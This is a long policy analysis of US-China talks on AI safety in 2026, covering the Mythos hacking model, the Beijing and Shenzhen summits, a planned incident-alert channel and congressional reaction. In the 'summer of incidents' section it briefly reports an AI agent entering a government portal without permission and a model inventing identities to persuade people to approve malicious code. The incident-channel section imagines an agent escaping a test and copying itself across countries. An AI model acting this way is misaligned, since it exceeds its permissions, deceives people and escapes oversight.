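After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to work out how to use it, and often has to combine it with others. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* relays reports that Mythos might be able to do this quickly too. Programmers had not yet repaired most of the flaws Mythos had found, so Anthropic limited access to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the partnership, called Project Glasswing, included no Chinese institutions at its start and later grew to 150 organisations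 in 15 countries.

Bessent met the heads of America's top banks to discuss how vulnerable the banks were, and the *Los Angeles Times* reports that the meeting alarmed him. He advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. Technology companies objected, and the White House assured them that any review would be voluntary. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the Treasury also worked with the 11 largest banks to repair their software and planned to do the same with smaller ones.

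A Chinese request for access to Mythos added to the alarm in Washington. At an unofficial meeting hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff to let China use the model, and they refused. Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says that news of the request alarmed officials at the National Security Council and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. Semafor wrote that Anthropic had refused access to "Beijing", but no Chinese official is known to have made the request. It is safer to say that a think tank asked, perhaps with the government's approval.

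The request suggests that some people in China took Mythos seriously. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, another DigiChina contributor, says that Beijing at first suspected either American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access, but then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics remained exposed. Jake Sullivan had found the Chinese less worried than the Americans in 2023, but by May 2026 he thought their sense of urgency had grown.

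Mythos probably explains why the Trump administration changed its mind about AI talks and which danger it wanted to discuss, but the two presidents were already due to meet because of the truce. On 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, a US Treasury official told reporters that Trump and Xi would discuss AI, including ways to coordinate on safety and on threats from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Officials also told the *Los Angeles Times* that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. However, the summit had been in preparation since the autumn, and the leaders had already named AI as a field for cooperation at Busan.

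### Why non-state actors came first

Both governments could worry about the same criminals because the American lead in AI was short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Mythos. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. If these estimates were right, a Chinese model with hacking abilities similar to Mythos's would probably exist by early 2027.

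Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. American companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret, but thieves might steal them. Geopolitechs concludes that neither country alone could keep such tools from criminals. If only one country restricted access to its models, criminals could use the other's.

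The subject also required little of either government's own hackers and soldiers. Terrorists and criminal gangs took no part in the talks, and neither president had to defend them. State hacking was much harder to discuss. When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said that he had, that Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and that "what they do, we do too."

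Any serious effort to keep powerful models from criminals would raise the question of whether companies should continue to publish model weights, a question that matters far more to Chinese developers than to American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure on open models as an indirect way to hold back its industry.

### From the Treasury's announcement to Beijing

By the end of April, the two governments were preparing for the summit while still in dispute over technology and trade. The White House had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers to copy its abilities, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this. Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI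 governance* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng both raised complaints about trade in a 30 April call to prepare for Trump's visit, according to The Star's *China, US economic chiefs raise complaints in 'candid' call* (2026).

Unofficial contacts also continued. Three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing from 22 April, discussing how humans might lose control of AI. They came away believing there was a basis for structured talks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*.

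On 6 May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering regular official talks. The proposed subjects were AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Bessent would lead for the United States. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* says Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, had been involved so far, while Reuters says Beijing had not yet designated a counterpart. Liao could help prepare the talks without leading them, so both reports can be true. On 7 May China's Foreign Ministry said it had no information to give.

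Bessent was an unusual choice to lead talks on dangerous technology, but he was already dealing with Mythos because of the banks, and he knew the Chinese trade negotiators. The White House had also lost its main AI official, David Sacks, who in 2025 had called the competition with China "fierce" (Mitchell (2026), in *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*). Sacks left his post as AI adviser in March for an outside advisory role, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

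Liao had a similar background. He had spent years in trade negotiations with the United States, whereas Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024, was a diplomat. Fudan's analysts thought the trade teams were the practical choice because they met more often than anyone else. The analysts also expected the teams to bring export controls into the AI talks.

On 10 May, three days before Trump arrived in Beijing, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI. How formal it would be was "yet to be determined".

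### What came out of the Beijing summit

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a CNBC interview on 14 May, the first day of the talks. He said the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. He did not name the other two risks in the *Wall Street Journal* report.

In the same interview, Bessent argued that the talks were possible, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, because the United States was "in the lead". He said China had a very advanced AI industry but was substantially behind. According to Domino Theory, he doubted that the two countries would be holding such talks if China had so large a lead. He may have meant that China would not have joined the talks, that the Americans would have had less influence in them, or both. He added that the United States would put its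 own "best practices" and "values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". By contrast, some Chinese observers believe that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small.

Trump was less definite. He told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on AI guardrails. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment.

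On 19 May, in answer to a question about AI from the state broadcaster CCTV, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges and had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). He spoke of developing AI, improving how countries govern it and serving the common welfare. He did not mention non-state actors, best practices or a protocol, so the Chinese government had confirmed the talks but not the subject Bessent had chosen for them.

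Bessent told Lawder in Paris the same day that the AI protocol was one of the summit's most important results, along with the arrangements for trade and investment. This time he named DeepSeek's tools as well as Mythos among those he wanted to keep from non-state actors. He expected officials to begin consulting within four to eight weeks, which meant by 14 July at the latest. The New York meeting took place more than two months after that date.

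The two governments published no joint text on AI and did not announce signing one. Neither gave a date, place or agenda for the first meeting, and China did not name its lead official. Only Bessent used the word "protocol." By contrast, the White House had announced in writing named boards for trade and investment. Semafor reported that American senators were divided over whether to trust China in such talks before the details were known.

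### How Chinese analysts read the same weeks

Some Chinese experts wanted the AI talks to address more than criminal misuse. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also feared that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and suggested that the two sides hold joint exercises to practice handling such accidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so he wanted China and the United States to agree on which uses were unacceptable and bring in other nuclear powers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. American participants in Geneva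 had complained that the Chinese considered loss of control an academic concern, but at least some influential Chinese experts took it seriously in May 2026.

China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also seemed open to a wide agenda, saying before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". But experts do not speak for the Chinese government, and Xie's remark did not commit it to anything.

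Fudan's analysts thought Bessent had spoken of non-state actors because both governments could accept a common threat that left military rivalry aside. They were more wary of his plan to spread American values, which they read as an attempt to set global rules. They also argued that he had publicly treated China as a peer for the first time. That seems overstated, since he had called China "substantially behind".

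Chip controls were less prominent than in Geneva. CSIS reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the leaders had not discussed them. Fudan's analysts quote him as saying only that they were "not a major topic". Trump first said the subject had not come up and then that it had. According to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), Beijing felt less urgent need for relief from the controls because it was moving faster towards making its own chips.

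Nvidia's stalled H200 chip sales to China support this. By the time of the summit, the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. The American rules required a share of the revenue to go to the US government and the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. According to Fudan's figures, Chinese-made chips had reached 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

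Chinese companies felt more urgency than their government. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, noted that the heads of leading Chinese AI laboratories were complaining openly about their lack of computing power. Lee describes a dispute in Beijing between officials who want companies to have the chips and security officials who fear dependence on an American supplier. China still cared about the controls, and Fudan's analysts called chips the most practical test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. But China could wait, and it no longer had to use a first meeting on AI to protest.

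Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts still feared joint testing would let US intelligence see inside Chinese models, while others thought a bilateral dialogue would weaken China's support for the United Nations. Many also doubted that an American promise would outlast a change of government or opposition in Congress. The first dialogue, for example, had not continued after the change of president.

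## The launch of the second US-China dialogue, May to December 2026

Scott Bessent had expected American and Chinese officials to begin consulting about AI by mid-July 2026. On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September instead, before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. The Washington Examiner relayed the report in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), writing that four sources expected Bessent to lead for the United States but that the two governments had not set a date. The technology analyst Paul Triolo thought a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He expected officials to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

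### A summer of incidents

Neither government has explained the delay. Relations over AI were tense that summer, and the Trump administration was still deciding what it wanted from American companies. It was discussing voluntary safety standards for new models with them and considering limits on their use of Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. After a hacking incident linked to China, it also pressed Anthropic to switch off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide.

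*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes two other incidents in which AI systems acted without human oversight. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. The protocol Bessent had wanted in May, to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, would not have prevented either incident, because both models were in the hands of their developers or ordinary users. A duty to warn other governments would at least have applied to both incidents.

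The incidents also changed the debate in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic then called for stricter regulation of frontier models. Amodei argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China, though he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States stay ahead. Each government thus suspected that a general slowdown would benefit the other, so incidents and misuse were easier subjects for talks.

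On 7 September Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing for a mid-September dialogue, which its sources called the first official US-China discussion devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. The United States wanted the two countries to cooperate in monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to the Reuters report as carried by the Deccan Chronicle (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). It had also floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could help prevent such attacks.

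A company that runs its own model can see how customers use it. If an account uses the model to search for weaknesses in a power company's network, the developer can close the account and warn other developers what to look for. This works less well for Chinese developers that publish their weights, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. American companies would also have had to tell Chinese competitors about attacks, including some that they might blame on the Chinese state. The two governments did not include the idea in what they announced later that month, and neither has said whether they dropped it or left it to the companies.

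A White House official told Reuters that "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". Officials from the two countries discussed AI on 20 September, but as one subject in a round of trade talks. The denial may have been literally true, or the White House may have dropped a separate AI meeting and used the trade round instead.

### New York, 20 September

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade envoy, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters on a Sunday, 129 days after the Beijing summit opened. Stanciuc explains that the bank took no part in the talks but lent the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the surrounding area. Lower-ranking officials continued the talks on Monday.

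The main American proposal was a "notification mechanism" through which each government would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He compared AI to other cross-border activities, in which he thought more openness between the two leading powers would help. He presented the mechanism as a means of communication, and it would not have bound either country as a treaty would.

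In New York, the two sides also discussed creating a formal AI dialogue, according to Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*. The presidents announced that dialogue five days later. When the officials left New York, they had agreed to meet again on AI but had no date, place or format.

Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and on the machines that make them. China had protested against the controls in its public account after Geneva, but it published no such protest about the AI talks after New York. Its officials may have raised the controls privately, or they may have seen no point in devoting a meeting to them four days before Xi was to meet Trump.

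The Chinese side said little about AI. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua put AI in its headline but did not mention the American proposal or name any danger. Chinese officials seldom commit to a new arrangement before their leader has approved it, so saying little did not necessarily mean they were reluctant.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under" the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. The ministry did not explain the wording, but the New York session could be called a first only with such a qualifier, because China and the United States had already held an official AI dialogue in Geneva. The wording also placed AI within the commerce ministry's own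 talks. The Foreign Ministry had led in Geneva, and the published Chinese delegation had not included the commerce ministry.

### AI talks run by economic officials

The Treasury was chosen to lead as much because of Bessent himself as because of the department. Trump and the Chinese negotiators both knew him well, and he had already worked on the danger that Mythos posed to banks. No other American official had both advantages, but his department does not test AI models or command armed forces.

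His role affected the agenda. A finance ministry is familiar with cyberattacks and alerts between governments, because it has to worry about attacks on banks and payment systems, but it is not familiar with military AI. In September the two governments dealt with military crises separately, through a memorandum that their armed forces were to sign. Loss of human control was not the main job of either the trade negotiators or the armed forces.

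It was odd that talks led by economic officials left out chip controls, since such officials might be expected to bargain over them. The Commerce Department administers the controls, and its head, Howard Lutnick, was not one of the four principals in New York. Bessent could therefore decline to discuss them without appearing to withhold a concession he had the power to make. But he also could not promise that Commerce would leave the controls unchanged between meetings.

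The trade calendar also set the dates of the AI talks. When the officials met in New York, the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare earth controls were both due to end on 10 November. At the summit, the presidents extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and announced another AI exchange for November, the month they would meet in Shenzhen. If the truce had collapsed that autumn, the officials due to hold the AI exchange would no longer have been available.

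This arrangement makes AI talks easier to continue than they were under the first dialogue. Officials had met in Geneva solely to discuss AI, so they would meet again only if both governments chose to arrange it. The trade teams had met eight times and would go on meeting whatever happened to AI, so adding an hour on AI takes little extra effort. But the same teams also have to settle tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths, usually just before a summit, which leaves less time for AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said in November that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might pick something easy so that they had results to show.

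### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi met at the White House on Thursday 24 September, during a state visit that ran from Wednesday to Friday. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appeared just before 11:30 p.m. on Friday. China's State Council published its English version on Saturday. The table shows what each says about AI.

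| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
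| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions match clause by clause, so officials almost certainly negotiated a common text, which each government then changed slightly. After Geneva, the governments had written separate accounts, each with a complaint about the other. In September 2026, the AI passages contained no complaint, and both mentioned benefits alongside risks, as China had wanted since the first dialogue. The Chinese government had always described AI talks as partly about development. On 28 September, it called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

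The difference in name could cause some misunderstanding, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" more broadly than most researchers, who reserve it for a future system that far surpasses humans. An official who joins the dialogue later, or a lawyer deciding whether an ordinary program's failure is an "SI incident", could easily think the American text covers much less than the Chinese one.

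"By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, while "in November" would not. It is harder to tell whether the verbs differ on purpose. Under the American wording, the dialogue existed from 25 September, while under the Chinese wording the governments had agreed to create it and might still have had work to do. Neither version specifies a chairman, a staff, how often the dialogue will meet after November, or whether it remains part of the trade consultations, where the commerce ministry had placed it two days earlier. The dialogue is a standing body in the sense that both leaders have said it exists, but it has few of the features that would keep it going without them.

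The two presidents also talked about AI differently. Xi told Trump that their countries could continue the dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he also said AI had to develop under human control, and contrasts this with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

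The agreement was possible partly because it required so little of either leader. It is compatible with Trump's position because a dialogue and an alert channel don't require any company to test a model, delay it or keep it from a customer. It is also compatible with Xi's phrase, since he did not say what human control would require of Chinese companies.

Other results of the summit were more definite. The two governments would negotiate lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the visit produced no major breakthroughs and that a one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

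### How the incident channel would work

Officials have described the channel in three slightly different ways. In New York, they said it was for incidents that could affect national security. The September texts mention only "incidents". In November, Bessent called it a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he also wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models.

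Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks out of a test and starts copying itself onto computers in several countries, including China. The company has to notice and tell its own government. Officials in Washington have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and send a message. Someone in Beijing has to receive it, understand it and pass it to people who can protect the computers. Those people will probably have questions, which somebody in Washington has to be authorised to answer. Of these steps, the two governments have publicly settled only that a message can be sent.

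The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment, the languages and how messages would be delivered. Nobody has published anything comparable for the AI channel.

EconoTimes notes that public statements do not say who would run the channel. If it stays with the Treasury and the Chinese trade negotiators, the people receiving a warning will be able to reach their leaders quickly but may not understand a technical message. The two governments' testing bodies would understand it, but China's testers belong to a network of institutes without authority over companies. A duty officer in each capital, with a list of specialists to call at any hour, would avoid both problems, but the governments would have to choose those specialists beforehand, which they had trouble doing for the first dialogue.

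The threshold for reporting is harder to set, as the incidents of the summer of 2026 show. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian portal was an American model, but the victim was neither American nor Chinese. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about it if the test were whether an incident involves a country's own models. Under a national security test, the answer would depend on whose security counts and on what the agent could have reached. A low threshold would produce many messages, each revealing to a rival some weakness of American or Chinese models. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked. The operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline dealt with that problem by sending test messages every hour.

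Models that anyone can download raise a further difficulty. If a criminal in a third country alters a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the model is still in some sense Chinese, but its developer may know nothing about the attack. The Americans would know first and would need to ask China about it, but the descriptions of the channel mention only warnings. The same problem arises when one government suspects the other of launching an attack by an unknown AI system. A government in that position wants to hear "that was not us, and we are trying to stop it", but it may have to ask first.

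Nothing published obliges either side to reply. This gap is serious because earlier channels failed when messages went unanswered. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after the 2001 collision near Hainan or the 2023 balloon incident, and the 2015 cybercrime hotline was created partly because earlier requests had received no reply. A rule that the receiving side must acknowledge a message within, say, an hour would let the sender know that a person had read the warning, without requiring the receiver to accept blame or reveal anything.

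To repair a flaw after an alert, engineers need to know where it is and how an attacker could use it, but another attacker would need the same information. Each government will therefore be tempted to send a warning too vague to be useful. The two sides could agree in advance on the minimum a warning should include, such as which kinds of systems are at risk and whether the incident is over, without requiring a description of the flaw. They have not announced any such minimum.

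A military accident could fall under both the AI channel and the promised memorandum between the armed forces. If an AI-controlled drone fired on a ship by mistake, officers might use the military line while the Treasury waited for word on the AI line, or each might assume the other was dealing with it. The two governments could easily decide in peacetime which line takes precedence, but neither has said that it has done so.

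### The agenda for Shenzhen

In October the two governments began to prepare for the presidents' next meeting, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported on 23 October that they were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the meeting, and that each was trying to shape the agenda. Neither published a proposed agenda, but their public statements suggest that the Americans wanted to talk about testing and incidents, while the Chinese preferred broader language about misuse, governance and development.

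Bessent described the American position most fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to share how they test new models before launch and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command".

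This programme was broader than the protocol Bessent had announced in May. Exchanging testing methods is much easier than testing together. American and Chinese officials can each describe how their evaluators check whether a model helps someone design a pathogen, and neither side has to hand over a model. That would address some Chinese experts' worry that joint tests might let American intelligence look inside Chinese models. But exchanging methods does not show whether a particular model is dangerous, or whether its developer used the methods.

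Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow AI development. He gave the speech on the day the tariff truce would have expired without the September extension.

On Monday 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new restrictions covered chips in data centres outside China that Chinese companies could rent remotely. Until then, a company that could not import a chip might still have been able to use it over the internet, and the department wanted to stop this. Bessent later said that remote access "has been curtailed".

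The timing was similar to that in 2023, when the United States restricted more of Nvidia's chips less than a month before the Woodside summit. This time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusation groundless. After the affair became public, Bessent and Lutnick had voiced different views on chip restrictions, though Bessent later played down the disagreement and said everyone was following Trump's instructions.

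China did not cancel the presidents' meeting or, as far as either government has said, withdraw from the AI dialogue. Xi was hosting the APEC summit and had a large stake in its success, so he had reason to overlook the new restrictions for a week. China also needed the chips less than before. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, still the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy with a licence. The episode is only modest evidence that the dialogue can survive a dispute over chips, because the dispute was three days old and China could still respond later.

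### An hour in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm visit. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about trade, American farmers, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. Taiwan was also on the agenda, so they cannot have spent long on AI.

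Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article attributes this view only to Xi, although it identifies points on which the two sides agreed, such as drawing up an action plan for "strategic stability". It does not specify whether the plan will cover AI, and it reports no reply from Trump about AI.

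The American account came mostly from remarks to reporters. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". If so, Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September, when he was reluctant to add any. Neither government has published a list of these guardrails, and the term could mean as little as the alert channel they had already announced.

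### An unwritten understanding on military AI

On 20 November, a day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Neither government's written account of the meeting includes this understanding.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

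These are very different commitments. Warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. If SI means AI in general, the first version could forbid such a gun when AI controls it. The second would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. The third covers only the decision to begin an operation, so once a general had ordered an attack, AI systems could choose every target without breaking the rule. No military is likely to want a computer to start a war unprompted, so either country would give up almost nothing by agreeing to the third version.

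The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement of two years earlier, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is not in writing, whereas both governments put the Lima statement in writing. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with the understanding but does not confirm it, and Bessent may have read a military meaning into a general remark that Trump had accepted. The presidents may also have agreed on something more specific that China did not want to publish. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

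Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the military understanding, but defence officials, who were not running the AI dialogue, would have to turn it into orders. The memorandum between the armed forces would be an obvious place to write it down. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He saw no conflict between that competition and the understanding.

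### Did the November round take place?

On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the AI talks as due that month. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that officials had held them. There are three plausible explanations. First, the governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and "exchange" is broad enough to include a conversation between presidents. Second, officials may have met alongside the summit without publishing an account. Third, the round may have been delayed, as the second round of the first dialogue was in 2024.

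The first explanation seems the most likely, because it would let both governments say that they had kept to their own text. It would also mean that the dialogue had not yet held its own meeting, since the New York session was part of the trade consultations and the Shenzhen session was part of a wide-ranging conversation between the two presidents.

Trump and Xi discussed both the AI dialogue and the Board of Trade at their summit in May, and Greer declared the Board operational in September. China's commerce ministry said the Board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its working group on farm goods would meet soon afterwards. Outsiders have no such information about the AI dialogue's meetings or next steps, even though many of the same officials are responsible for both.

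Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials have left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce for that meeting, and the truce expires less than a month later. Neither government has announced an AI item for Miami, a date for another round of the dialogue, or a date for opening the incident channel.

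## How the 2026 talks were received

In the United States, Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 drew much more criticism than the AI talks announced during it. Members of both parties attacked the invitation and Trump's policies on trade and Taiwan, while most who mentioned the AI talks supported them. Other governments were more concerned about who would make the rules.

### Congress

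Three senators gave Semafor their views in May, just after the Beijing summit. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported the administration because he wanted "some kind of international agreement" on the limits of AI. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was not opposed but wanted to know the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, doubted that China could be trusted and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

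Three senators are a small sample of the 100 in the chamber, but their answers fit Semafor's observation that the debate did not follow party lines. Whether Blumenthal's fear is justified depends on what the officials exchange. If the two countries tested models together, Chinese officials might learn how American systems work, but a warning that an AI agent has escaped would reveal much less. The September agreement did not provide for joint testing or access to models.

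By September, Democrats had begun to campaign for the talks. On the 18th, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led 26 other House Democrats in writing to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They asked for shared standards and red lines, a standing channel for AI emergencies, action to keep advanced AI from third parties, and contact between American and Chinese safety researchers, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

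Seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump on the 23rd, the day before he met Xi. "We support this dialogue," they wrote, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical means of checking that both countries complied. They asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development as well. They cited US-Soviet arms agreements as precedent, and said that Congress should not wait for a deal with China before strengthening American safeguards.

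All 46 members who signed these two letters were Democrats. Republicans who liked the talks had little reason to write to Trump urging him to do what he was already doing, so their absence doesn't show that they opposed the talks. In IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), Steve Daines of Montana praised constructive engagement between the two leading competitors in AI, though he said the United States had to stay ahead. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised against inviting Xi, whom he called a "brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator". He still hoped the two presidents would make some progress on AI, according to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026).

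The harshest Democratic criticism was about trade rather than the AI security talks. Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store" by accepting weak Chinese promises on farm goods and critical minerals. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said of chip exports that Trump was handing China the technology it needed to win the AI race. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter from H200 sales in China, so legal sales of that chip had not yet given China much, though smuggled chips were a separate problem.

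On the 23rd, Elizabeth Warren appeared with Schumer at a press conference to demand tighter controls and also signed Van Hollen's letter supporting AI talks. Andy Kim, who had been open to talks in May, joined them at the press conference. They evidently saw no conflict between talking to China about AI and denying it chips, and neither had the Biden administration in 2024.

Warren also argued that Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China. The Democrats wanted votes on two bipartisan bills. One, introduced by the Republican Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to include location tracking. The other, led by the Republican Pete Ricketts, would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Both were part of a defence bill that had stalled until after the November elections. If Congress passed them,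 Bessent or his successor would have less room to offer China looser controls in return for promises about AI, an exchange that many American analysts fear.

On 5 November, after the elections, James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat from Virginia, said the Chinese Communist Party did not want "rogue AI agents" in its water systems any more than Americans did. Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* that he considered continued talks necessary.

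### What American voters thought

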